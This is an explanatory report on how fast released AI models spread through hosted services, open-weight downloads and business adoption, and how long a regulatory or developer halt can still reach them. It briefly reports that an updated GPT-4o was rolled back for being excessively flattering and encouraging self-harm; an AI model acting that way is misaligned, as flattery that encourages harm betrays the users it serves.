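# How fast newly released AI models spread, and how long a halt can still work

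## What a halt has to reach once a model is released

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds to an input. To use the model, someone has to load the weights onto suitable computers and run them. Some developers keep the weights on servers that they or their business partners control and sell access over the internet (hosted models). Others publish the weights for anyone to download (open-weight models).

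A halt here means an order or decision that stops people from using a model already released. Governments have recently gained powers to demand one, and developers sometimes withdraw a model on their own. A common argument holds that a halt has to come within days or weeks of release because new models spread so fast. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what is spreading. A hundred million new users and a hundred thousand new copies of the weights both count as "spread", but they affect an authority's ability to stop the model in very different ways.

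### Hosted models

When somebody types a question into ChatGPT, the app sends the text to a data centre, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The user never holds the weights. Other companies' software reaches the model through an API, an interface that takes requests from programs. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *Beyond Release* (2025) that an API operator can monitor the traffic, limit it, and block any user at any time. The operator can switch a model off for everyone by blocking every user. In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, "retired" means that every request to the model fails.

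Large developers also sell through cloud companies, and whether they can stop a model there by themselves depends on who operates the servers. Anthropic, a well-documented example, runs the service on its own API and on Claude Platform on AWS, which it sells through Amazon's cloud business. It also runs the Claude models sold through Microsoft's Foundry marketplace, even where the machines are Microsoft's, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Anthropic can therefore stop the model by itself in all these places.

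On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's own marketplace for models, by contrast, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team owns and the developer can't access, according to AWS's *Data protection* documentation. AWS operates the whole stack and sets the usage limits. Google runs a version of the Claude service on similar terms. A halt on these platforms therefore requires Amazon or Google to act, even if a phone call from Anthropic is enough to get them to do so.

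In routine retirements, operators can stop serving the same model months apart. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on its own platforms on 15 June 2026. Databricks, a data-software company that resells several developers' models, lists 9 October 2026 as its retirement date for the model, almost four months later. Databricks also plans to redirect requests for one of Google's Gemini models to a newer version, so that customers' software will keep working with a different model. An emergency halt need not follow these schedules, but it does have to reach the same operators. If an order binds only the developer, a reseller could keep serving the model until somebody tells it to stop.

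The companies that build products on the API, one level below the operators, need no order. Make, whose customers build automated workflows, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow still using the retired models would fail after that date. Like Make's customers, some of the people affected by a halt would have no contract with the developer and may not know which model their tool depends on.

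### Open-weight models

A developer releases an open-weight model by uploading its files to a public repository, most often one run by the company Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Downloading models* gives a few lines of code for copying the files, or a single command that clones the entire repository. The copy is complete and runs without further contact with the publisher, who cannot disable it.

People then fine-tune the models they have downloaded (train them further on their own data), merge them with other models, or compress them, and publish the results as new models, called derivatives. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open-weight models often go through many stages of modification and redistribution, frequently across jurisdictions. Taking down the original model's page does not remove the derivatives.

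Someone who has a model's weights still needs hardware to run them. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, needed at least eleven high-end Nvidia processors at its original precision. A quantized copy, which stores each number at lower precision, needed eight, at an upfront cost of at least $200,000. Smaller models need less hardware, and a cut-down version of R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, ran on a personal computer. Many users of big open-weight models avoid buying hardware by renting a cloud machine and installing the model themselves, or by paying a hosting company that runs it for them and charges by the amount of text.

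A halt order can bind the companies that host a model, because they are identifiable businesses. Casper and colleagues say that ceasing to serve a model can make it much less accessible, but that no reliable method exists to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. They compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the earlier version after finding that the new one was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm. Later that year OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a release it could not reverse in the same way.

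Repositories can remove files, but whether they should is a hard question. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) treats them as one of the trickiest cases in platform governance, since a model can both contain objectionable content and serve as an open-ended tool. Announcing a removal can also set off copying, as it did in May 2025, when Civitai, a site for sharing image models, said it would delete models made to reproduce the likeness of real people. It gave uploaders a short period of notice, and users organised to download the models and re-upload more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face under bland names such as "Test model". A separate website linked each deleted model to its new location. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which reported the episode, cited researchers who had counted at least 50,000 deletions, so roughly a tenth of the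 deleted models had reappeared on Hugging Face alone. Nobody knows how many more were saved on private disks. These were niche models with a determined following, and a large language model is more cumbersome to hoard.

The table sets out who would have to act in each place where a released model can run.

| Where the model runs | Who must act | What they can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own apps and API | The developer | All use there, for everyone or for chosen accounts |
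| Cloud marketplace where the developer operates the service | The developer | All use there |
| Cloud marketplace where the reseller operates the service | The reseller | All use there |
| Products built on an API | Nobody further | Their requests fail once the operator acts |
| Hosting company serving open weights | Each hosting company | Use on its own servers |
| Open weights on a rented cloud machine | The customer, or the cloud company by closing the account | That one installation, if anyone finds it |
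| Open weights on the user's own hardware | The owner | Nothing that anyone else controls |

The table omits public repositories because downloading a model from one is not the same as using it. The repository or the uploader can only stop further downloads from that page.

### What spread changes

Spread has three effects on a halt, and the argument for speed tends to run them together.

The simplest case is use before the halt. If a model gives dangerous advice once in every million conversations, a week with fifty million conversations a day produces about 350 cases, and a week with five million a day produces about 35. A quicker halt prevents more of them. For a hosted model, the cases stop when the operators switch it off. This arithmetic assumes that harm grows in proportion to use, which is reasonable for bad advice but much less so for a weapon that one skilled person might build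 with the model's help.

Dependence is the work that would stop or get worse if the model disappeared. It makes a halt more disruptive but no less effective. Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and advises them to test a replacement well before the date. The notice period roughly indicates how long an orderly switch takes, and an emergency halt would give customers none of that time. An authority can still order a halt when millions of people rely on the model, but it may hesitate because the halt would do more damage and meet more objections. Dependence also varies with how easily customers can move to another model. Where a reseller can redirect requests to a near-equivalent, dependence may be fairly small even if the model has many users.

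Uncontrolled copies limit what a halt order can achieve. A copy is uncontrolled when neither the developer nor any host bound by the order can switch it off. The number of users doesn't determine how many such copies exist. A hosted model can gain a hundred million users in a month and still have no uncontrolled copies, unless its weights are stolen. An open-weight model that only a few thousand people have downloaded may already be impossible to withdraw.

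None of this applies to a halt to training. A model still in training has no customers, and its weights sit in data centres that the developer owns or rents. An order to stop the run works as well on the hundredth day as on the first, however widely the developer's earlier models have spread. The exception is further training of a model whose weights are already public, which anyone with a copy and enough hardware can do.

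### The halt window

The halt window measures how long an authority has to act after a model is released. It is the period during which a halt would still leave no more than a stated share of the model's use running. This report introduces both the term and the definition.

Suppose that three hosting companies handle 97 per cent of an open-weight model's use, private copies account for the other 3 per cent, and the authority will tolerate 5 per cent of use continuing after a halt. An order that binds all three companies is still inside the window. If private copies grow to 8 per cent of use over the next six weeks, the window closes during that time. If one of the companies handles a fifth of the use and is in a country where the order has no force, the window was never open, because that company's share alone exceeds 5 per cent.

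How long a halt can still work does not depend on the total number of users. If the order covers every operator of a hosted model, a halt can work indefinitely, since even in the second year it would leave nothing running. For an open-weight model, the answer depends heavily on what share the authority will accept still running after a halt, which should depend on the kind of harm it fears. A remainder of 5 per cent might be acceptable for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which harms ordinary users who would mostly accept whatever version the app offered them. Hardly any remainder is acceptable if the model could help a single malicious person cause a disaster, and a halt may then come too late after the first few downloads.

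The definition leaves out dependence on purpose. A halt can be well inside its window and still cost too much to be worth ordering.

### The argument for halting early

The strongest argument for halting a model quickly is based on the spread of copies rather than the number of users. Evidence that a model is dangerous builds up slowly, because testers miss things before release and some harms appear only after many people have used the model in ways nobody tested. Meanwhile, people copy the weights, which permanently reduces what a halt can reach. If an authority halts a model that turns out to be harmless, it can lift the order, and users lose some weeks of service. If it waits for certainty about a dangerous model, it may no longer be able to act by the time it is certain. It should therefore be ready to act on incomplete evidence, and the faster the model is being copied, the less evidence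 it should wait for.

CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a think-tank report from mid-2025, comes close to this position. It warns that open-weight models come with "no undo button", that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far doesn't prove safety, and that governments should act before the window for meaningful intervention closes. However, it mostly proposes assessment before release, with openness granted in proportion to demonstrated safety. If thousands of people copy a model on its first day, an order to halt on the third day is hardly better than one on the thirtieth, and only the decision whether to publish still has full effect. For open-weight models, the argument for a quick halt therefore holds only if copying is irreversible but slow enough for a few days or weeks to make a difference. For a hosted model, it holds only if use or dependence grows so fast that delay makes matters significantly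 worse, which is a weaker claim than that the ability to act is lost.

Some legal powers to withdraw a released model already exist. *Article 93*, in the European Commission's text of the EU's AI Act, lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. This power has been enforceable since 2 August 2026, although *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogue with providers as the Commission's first tool of choice. In urgent cases, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) also allows interim measures, which can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, before formal proceedings begin. The United States has used export-control law, most visibly in a June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and a sister model for all customers,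 which the company announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The European powers are directed at providers, and the American order went to a developer. That approach suits a hosted model, because its developer can cut off most use directly and press its resellers to cut off the rest. The provider of an open-weight model can comply fully by taking down its page and ending its own service, but that leaves every downloaded copy running.

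## User counts: ChatGPT and the models later shipped to its users

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is the usual example of how fast AI spreads. Because it is a hosted product, its growth affects a halt mainly by increasing the harm done beforehand and the disruption afterwards. Most of the growth figures come from OpenAI, and what they count has changed several times since 2022. They also describe the product rather than any one model, and OpenAI has repeatedly replaced the model inside it.

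### The first two months

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Commentators still say it reached a million users in five days and 100 million in two months. In *How popular is ChatGPT?*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) traced both figures to their sources. The million-user figure came from a single tweet by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) later reported in *How People Use ChatGPT* that it had more than a million registered users by 5 December. Their paper specifies that the figure counts registered users, but it isn't independent confirmation, because several of them work at OpenAI.

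*ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported that the 100 million figure was an outside estimate by the investment bank UBS, based on data from Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gave a higher number from the UBS note, 123 million monthly unique visitors. ChatGPT required an account until April 2024, so some of those visitors may have left at the login page.

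ChatGPT's user count went from one million on day 5 to 100 million on day 61, which is 6.6 doublings in 56 days, or one about every eight days. This is a poor measure of growth because the first figure counts accounts registered since launch and the second counts visitors in a single month. A fairer comparison uses only UBS's estimates, which ITIF (2023), an American technology-policy think tank, reports as 57 million users by the end of December and 100 million by the end of January. Those figures give a doubling time of about 38 days, or 28 days if the January figure is 123 million instead. Part of the difference from eight days is real slowing, since any successful product's user count multiplies quickly while it is close to zero.

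The choice of doubling time matters a lot for a halt. A week's delay adds about 80 per cent to the number of users if that number doubles every eight days, but 14 per cent if it doubles every 38 days.

### Weekly users since 2023

In November 2023, Altman announced that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users (Mezha, 2023). UBS had given the same figure for monthly users in January. A weekly count is stricter, because someone who opens the app once a month appears in every monthly figure but in only about one weekly figure in four. ChatGPT probably grew between January and November, but these two figures can't show by how much.

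OpenAI has mostly reported weekly users since then. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* gives 500 million for March 2025 and 800 million for October, and OpenAI (2025) itself gave "800M+" at its developer conference that month. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave 1.2 billion on 29 September 2026. *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, compiles the whole series. The last column below shows each interval divided by the number of doublings it contains.

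| Period | Weekly users | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to August 2024 | 100 million to 200 million | about 9 months |
| August 2024 to February 2025 | 200 million to 400 million | about 6 months |
| End of March to early October 2025 | 500 million to 800 million | about 9 months |
| October 2025 to late February 2026 | 800 million to 900 million | about 28 months |
| Late February to August 2026 | 900 million to 1 billion | about 3 years |
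| August to late September 2026 | 1 billion to 1.2 billion | 4 to 8 months |

OpenAI announces round numbers as it passes them, so growth rates calculated over short intervals are unreliable. If "more than 900 million" in February 2026 was actually 940 million, the doubling time for that winter falls from 28 months to 20. The full year from October 2025 to September 2026 gives a more reliable estimate, also about 20 months. At that rate, a week's delay adds less than 1 per cent to the number of users.

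Growth within that year was uneven. The Information reported in late July 2026 that ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users, seven months after the company's target date. In November Adam Fry, who leads the consumer product, said the count had risen by 200 million in two months to 1.2 billion, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. But OpenAI had already claimed 1.2 billion in September, and the newest figure, which IT之家 relays from a Bloomberg report of 2 December, is still "more than 1.2 billion". Either growth slowed sharply after September or the company didn't update the number.

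The definition of "user" has also changed. Chatterji and colleagues count logged-in users by email address and logged-out users by browser cookie, so a person who has two accounts, or who uses two devices without logging in, counts twice. Their figures for ChatGPT's first two anniversaries, more than 100 million and almost 350 million, include only logged-in users. Their figure for July 2025, more than 700 million, also includes logged-out users, so part of the apparent doubling in eight months may come from the wider definition. All three figures exclude users on business and education plans.

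In July 2026 OpenAI announced a billion "active users" without saying whether that was a weekly count. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) notes that the figure covered all of the company's products, including its programming tool Codex. The September recap likewise refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". But Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reports that Altman said on stage the same day that 1.2 billion people used ChatGPT every week. The difference between the company-wide and ChatGPT counts may be small, since ChatGPT accounts for most of OpenAI's users.

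Offhand remarks are less reliable evidence than announcements. In April 2025 Altman said that "something like 10% of the world" used OpenAI's systems a lot, and Fortune (2025) reported this as about 800 million users. OpenAI's count had been 500 million two weeks earlier and did not reach 800 million until October.

Outsiders can only partly check OpenAI's user counts. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) uses a panel that records households' web browsing. ChatGPT sessions per household tripled between October 2024 and July 2025, and the paper's breakdown implies that the share of households using ChatGPT rose 2.3-fold. OpenAI's weekly count rose 2.8-fold over the same months, which is reasonably close for two such different measures. Epoch AI, a research institute, found a wider gap. Traffic to ChatGPT's website grew about 1.5-fold in the year to November 2025, while OpenAI's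 user count roughly tripled. Epoch suggests that people moved from the website to the phone app, which the traffic data don't include. The app's 1.9 billion downloads in a year make that plausible, but web traffic can't confirm it.

### Adding a new model to an existing product

None of these doubling times measures how fast a new model spreads. When a company adds a model to an existing product, the people already using that product (the installed base) don't have to hear about the model or sign up for anything. Threads, which Meta launched in July 2023, showed the effect of an installed base on a social network. People could join with their Instagram accounts, and Mezha reports that Threads gained 100 million users in less than a week. By October it had slightly fewer than 100 million monthly users, so the early sign-ups overstated lasting use.

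A new feature can also bring in new users. Altman said a million people signed up in an hour after OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new image generator in March 2025 (Morris 2025, *Sam Altman says 1 million people signed up for ChatGPT*). Chatterji and colleagues found that, among all users, the share of messages involving images and other media jumped in April and then fell back, but was still just over 7 per cent in July 2025, up from 2 per cent a year earlier.

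On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT for both free users and subscribers. ChatGPT had just passed 700 million weekly users and was growing by less than 2 per cent a week. Fewer people than that could have used GPT-5 on its first day, because not every weekly user opens the app on a given day, and enterprise and education customers were due to get the model a week later. Even so, a model launched as ChatGPT's default can reach hundreds of millions of people on its first day.

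Message counts are more useful than user counts for judging a halt. Consumers sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in late June 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues. If a new default model answered all of them and gave dangerous advice in one reply per million, that would be about 2,600 dangerous replies a day from the start. A new product with a million equally active users would produce about four a day.

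An installed base is a reason to act fast because harm runs at a high and nearly constant rate from launch, not because growth accelerates. Each day of delay adds about as much harm as the day before. If OpenAI keeps the previous model ready to run, it can move everyone back as quickly as it moved them to the new one. In the first few days that would disrupt little, since users won't have had time to build work around abilities only the new model has.

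### Staged rollouts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, more gradually. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the rollout began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations. Subscribers on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans were to get the model "over the coming days", as were customers of the API, Microsoft's Azure cloud and Amazon Bedrock. The announcement did not list ChatGPT's free users among the recipients.

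This made the possible audience much smaller. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers and 9 million paying business users in February 2026, and more than 100 million paying customers combined by December, according to IT之家. If the September figure lay between those totals, the plans with access to Astra covered roughly 5 to 8 per cent of the 1.2 billion weekly users. This estimate excludes API customers, some of which serve large audiences.

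OpenAI also released Dots in stages. Dots, one of the products built on Astra, is an assistant that keeps working while its user is away (爱范儿, *OpenAI 年度发布会最全总结*, 2026). On 29 September, OpenAI opened it only to two of its more expensive plans, Pro and Business Premium (赛博禅心, *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, 2026). Plus subscribers, and Pro subscribers in Europe, had to wait until December (Sostav, *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн*, 2026).

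A staged rollout allows time to find faults while fewer people are exposed, but it can miss rare ones. If a model fails dangerously once in a million messages and its first users send 100,000 messages a day, they will trigger the fault about once every ten days, so a stage that lasts a weekend will probably miss it. Staging also does little against deliberate misuse if the early customers include a capable attacker. Once Astra was on Bedrock, a halt had to cover Amazon too, however few people were using the model there.

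GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, took about 24 months to reach a million users. The Decoder's *OpenAI's ChatGPT breaks user records* points out that OpenAI staggered access to GPT-3. ChatGPT was free and open to anyone who signed up. It was also much easier to use than a model offered mainly to programmers, so access rules explain only part of the difference. Still, the developer largely decides how many people a hosted model reaches in its first week.

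### DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek grew quickly without an existing user base comparable to ChatGPT's. The company released its phone app in mid-January 2025 and its R1 model on 20 January. By 27 January the app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, ahead of ChatGPT. Chinese app trackers estimated that it had between just over 20 million and 30 million daily users around 1 February. The higher figure is from the analytics firm QuestMobile. ChatGPT had averaged 13 million unique daily users in its second month, according to ITIF.

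The comparison is rough because the methods differ and DeepSeek's audience already knew what a chatbot was. It still shows that a free app can gain tens of millions of users within weeks of launch. That growth was slower than GPT-5's spread through ChatGPT, but it left governments little time to study the app before deciding whether to restrict it, and several soon restricted it. The app's user count also omits everyone who ran R1 elsewhere.

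### What user counts leave out

No outside auditor has published a check of OpenAI's user numbers, and high numbers help the company raise money. A stock-market listing may change this somewhat, because a public prospectus would make OpenAI legally answerable for misstatements, although auditors normally check the accounts and not the user counts. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and is expected to list by early 2027.

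The totals rarely show which model people used. Chatterji and colleagues list GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 among the models that have run ChatGPT, and add that OpenAI occasionally updates a model's weights without replacing it. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI was offering GPT-6 Astra alongside the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol and Luna. An authority that wanted to halt one model would need to know its share of traffic, which OpenAI has but the 1.2 billion figure doesn't show.

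Counts of ChatGPT users also miss people who reach OpenAI's models through other companies' software. Search Engine Journal's *Timeline Of ChatGPT Updates & Key Events* lists Snapchat and Instacart among the first businesses to build on the ChatGPT API in March 2023. API traffic has grown much faster than the number of people using the app. The API handled 200 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a minute in 2023 and 6 billion in October 2025, according to Altman's figures in Willison's *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (2025). At that rate, the volume doubled about every five months. In 2026 OpenAI put the figure at more than 15 billion tokens a minute.

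A weekly count also doesn't measure dependence. Somebody who asks for one recipe counts the same as somebody who uses ChatGPT all day at work. Activity per user is a better guide, and Chatterji and colleagues found that it rose in every group of users and was highest among the earliest sign-ups. This suggests that reliance on ChatGPT builds over months and years, though it is reliance on the product rather than on a particular model, and may carry over from one model to the next.

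We can't tell from a user count whether anyone could stop the use. On 20 March 2023, when ChatGPT had perhaps 100 million monthly users, an outage cut off all of them for several hours, according to the Search Engine Journal timeline. If OpenAI deliberately shut ChatGPT down today, 1.2 billion users would lose access. DeepSeek could shut down its app, which has far fewer users, just as easily, but it could not shut down the copies of R1 that people have downloaded.

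## Usage logs and surveys: how fast businesses adopt and switch models

Business records, unlike ChatGPT's user counts, can show how quickly people take up a particular model. Operators charge API customers by the token and price each model separately, so companies that route requests or track spending can see when customers move to a new version. Their records show many businesses moving within weeks, while national surveys show firms taking up AI over several years. These findings are compatible because starting to use AI takes much more work than changing the model in software that already uses it.

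### Connecting a business to a model

Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort incoming claims. It needs an account with the developer or a cloud company, and a large firm will usually negotiate a contract covering price, liability and how the provider may use its data. Security and legal staff check which customer records would leave the firm's systems. Programmers write code that sends each claim to the model through the API with a set of instructions, then files the answer. They test it on old claims whose outcomes they know, and rewrite the instructions until the results are good enough. Then the firm has to decide which claims a person still reads and who is responsible for mistakes. In a cautious industry, this process can take many months.

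Replacing the model later skips most of that work. Every API request includes the model's name. Willison (2026) noted when OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out that programmers can call it by writing "gpt-6.2-astra". A firm that already sends requests to OpenAI can try the new model by changing that name, with the same account and mostly the same code.

A new model may format its answers differently or take an old instruction too literally, so careful firms repeat their tests before switching. Moving to another developer's model takes more work, because the request format and the contract usually differ too. Cloud marketplaces reduce this work. A firm that buys models through Amazon Bedrock already has an account, a billing arrangement and a security review with Amazon, so it can often add another developer's model without repeating those steps.

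Some customers get a new model without changing anything. Many API operators offer aliases, names that call whichever version the operator currently assigns. OpenAI's "chatgpt-4o-latest", for instance, followed the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT. Databricks' planned redirection of Gemini requests has the same effect. With an alias, a new model can reach a firm's customers before anyone at the firm has tested it. Aliases also make a halt easier, since the operator can point the name back to the previous version and the firm's software keeps running, whereas requests that name the halted version exactly would fail.

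### Upgrading to a newer version

In mid-2025 Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications. It reported that 45 per cent of Anthropic's users had moved to Claude 4 Sonnet within a month of its release, while the share on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83 to 16 per cent. Menlo concluded that when new models come out, "switching happens in weeks".

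These figures probably exaggerate the speed. Menlo doesn't give a date for the 83 per cent, and Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, three months before Claude 4, so some customers must have left the oldest version before the newest came out. If Menlo counted each customer under only one model, Claude 4 Sonnet's 45 points can't account for the whole 67-point fall. The sample is also small: if half the respondents used Claude, the 45 per cent has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. It leaves out ordinary small businesses, because the startups had all raised at least $5 million and the enterprises had at least 5,000 employees. Menlo also gains if other investors believe that customers switch quickly to each new Claude model. But even if the true figure was 34 per cent, a third of the customers moved in about a month.

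Spending records from 2026 show the same pattern and depend less on memory. Vantage sells software for tracking technology bills, and its *Model index* (2026) ranks models by how much its customers spend on them. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and in the first two weeks of August it accounted for 31.6 per cent of their spending, more than any other model. Its predecessor, Opus 4.8, fell from first place in July to third, with 12.4 per cent. A higher price can inflate a model's share of spending, but Opus 5 also had more developers using it, 10,570 against 6,809 for Opus 4.8. The August figures cover only half a month, and Vantage's customers may switch sooner than most because they watch their AI bills closely and probably use a lot of AI.

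Ramp, an American company that issues corporate cards and pays invoices for businesses, found a slower start for some flagship models. It can see the daily token use of customers who manage their AI spending through its software. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25 per cent of the tokens these customers bought from OpenAI in July 2026, while the more expensive Claude Fable 5 made up 6 per cent of their Anthropic tokens in its first month. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 that July, according to a news report quoted by Willison (2026), so reaching a quarter of OpenAI tokens within weeks was still a fast start. Ramp warns that this sample leans towards technology firms and that adoption among its customers as a whole is probably lower.

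Price explains part of the difference in adoption between models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that the most capable models' share of tokens peaked at 53 per cent in August and then fell to 45 per cent. Some businesses had made cheaper models the company-wide default. A firm can therefore slow a model's spread among its staff by changing one administrative setting. Investor Tomasz Tunguz found an even stronger preference for cheap models on OpenRouter, which offers hundreds of models. He reports that about 84 per cent of tokens there went to models below the state of the art in August 2026.

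In Menlo's survey, 23 per cent of respondents had not changed models over the previous year, while 66 per cent had upgraded to a newer model from the same developer. If about a quarter of customers stay on an old version for a year, a new model takes a long time to reach everyone, even if the first customers switch quickly.

### Moving to another developer

OpenRouter gives customers access to many developers' models through a single account and API. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed records of more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, mostly between November 2024 and November 2025. They could see details such as the time, the model and the number of tokens, but not the text of the requests.

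New open-weight models often reached heavy, routine use on the platform within weeks of release. In late 2024, two DeepSeek models handled more than half of open-weight traffic. A year later, no single model held more than a quarter of it, and newcomers such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models each had a substantial share. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, went from no traffic to a considerable amount in three months. These gains tended to last beyond the launch weeks, which suggests that customers were using the models for regular work, not just trying them.

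All five authors worked at OpenRouter or at the venture-capital firm a16z, and they had commercial reasons to show a fast-moving market. The bigger problem is that OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy. Its customers have already handled the contract and programming for every model it lists, so switching developers takes no more effort than upgrading to a newer model from the same developer. The results therefore show how fast businesses can switch when there are almost no obstacles. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover little of what large enterprises do and none of the models people run on their own hardware.

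The shift was even sharper on AI Gateway, a similar service, where DeepSeek's share of tokens grew to 17 per cent in a single month after it released its V4 models. Its share of spending stayed near 1 per cent, so the measured adoption of a very cheap model can depend heavily on whether tokens or spending are counted. These figures come from a repost on the forum Host Hunters and deserve less weight than Ramp's or OpenRouter's own publications.

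Ordinary firms change developers much less often. Only 11 per cent of Menlo's respondents had done so in the previous year. In the 2024 edition of Menlo's survey, quoted by Willison (2024), the most common reasons for moving to a new model were security and safety (46 per cent), price (44 per cent) and performance (42 per cent). If firms act on safety concerns, an official warning about a model might persuade some to stop using it before any order came.

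Most firms seem to add a second supplier instead of replacing the first. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) reports that the share of its business customers paying Anthropic rose from 24.4 to 30.6 per cent in March 2026. The share paying OpenAI hardly moved, judging by Ramp's figures for the gap between the two companies in February and March. Some customers may have left OpenAI while others joined, which these totals would not show. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) gives clearer evidence. In June 2026, 5.8 per cent of the businesses paying for AI used platforms that serve many developers' models, and 96.4 per cent of those businesses also paid OpenAI or Anthropic directly.

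A second supplier is useful in a halt because the firm already has an account and perhaps some working code to fall back on. Contracts don't seem to be much of an obstacle. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, writes in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that customers have the upper hand in negotiations with OpenAI and Anthropic, based on what businesses have told him. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* describes the cost of switching between the two companies' coding tools as "minimal". That may well be true for programmers, who can open a different tool the next morning, but less true for an insurer that has spent two years tuning its instructions to one model.

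### How long customers stay

Customers who adopt a model in its first weeks may already find it hard to give up. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped OpenRouter's users by the month they began using a model. About 40 per cent of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active five months later. Users who started later were less likely to stay.

The paper's explanation is that each new model makes some tasks possible for the first time. Customers who had been waiting for such a model build their software around it and have little reason to leave, while those who arrive later are mostly comparing options. This is plausible, but another explanation may be that the most committed customers try new models sooner and would stay longer with any model that worked. Where no such early group formed, as with Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick, the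 paper infers that the model was never good enough at anything new.

The retention figure may overstate dependence, because it counts users as active if they returned during the month, even if they had moved most of their work elsewhere. About 60 per cent of the launch users had also left by then. Still, if the explanation is right, a halt in the first month would cut off many customers who had found no other model able to do the task and would have no earlier version to return to.

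### Surveys of first adoption

The US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses about AI every two weeks. The sample represents all American employers outside farming (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026), so hairdressers and building firms count as much as software companies. In September 2023, 3.7 per cent of firms said they used AI to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the share had risen to about 10 per cent, doubling roughly every 18 months.

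The Bureau then changed its question, asking from 17 November 2025 about AI in "any business function" (Poleg 2026), and the reported share nearly doubled to 18 per cent. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the old wording had confused software companies, which don't make goods in the way a factory does, and had missed AI used in finance, sales and customer service. The jump is therefore almost useless for estimating how many firms took up AI that month. With the new question, the share reached 22 per cent in July 2026. At that rate of growth, it would double in about 28 months.

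Firms also seem to know well in advance that they will adopt AI. In early 2025 about 9 per cent planned to be using it within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use by the end of June matched those plans. TechInformed reports a similar match a year later, when over 20 per cent expected to use AI and just over 21 per cent did. Forecasts in 2023 had been too optimistic, but the accuracy of the later ones suggests that firms adopt AI through budgets, approvals and projects rather than on impulse after each new release.

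Estimates of AI use depend heavily on which firms a survey counts and whether it gives large firms more weight. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper based on extra questions in the Census survey, gives the share of firms using AI and the share of workers those firms employ. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) breaks the results down by firm size. Ramp counts businesses that pay for AI, and its January figure appears in Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026).

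| Group | Share using or paying for AI | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All US employers outside farming (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | 18% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| US firms with at least 250 employees (Census Bureau) | 37% | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Ramp's business customers (Axios) | nearly 47% | January 2026 |
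| Very large US firms in information, professional services and finance (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*) | 50–60% | November 2025 to January 2026 |

Ramp's figure is high because its customers tend to adopt technology early, as Axios points out, although leaving out staff who use free tools lowers it. People sometimes quote it as if it described the whole economy. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, stated that more than half of "all businesses" paid for AI by September 2026. That fits the 55.9 per cent Ramp found among its customers, but the Census Bureau's share for all employers is less than half that.

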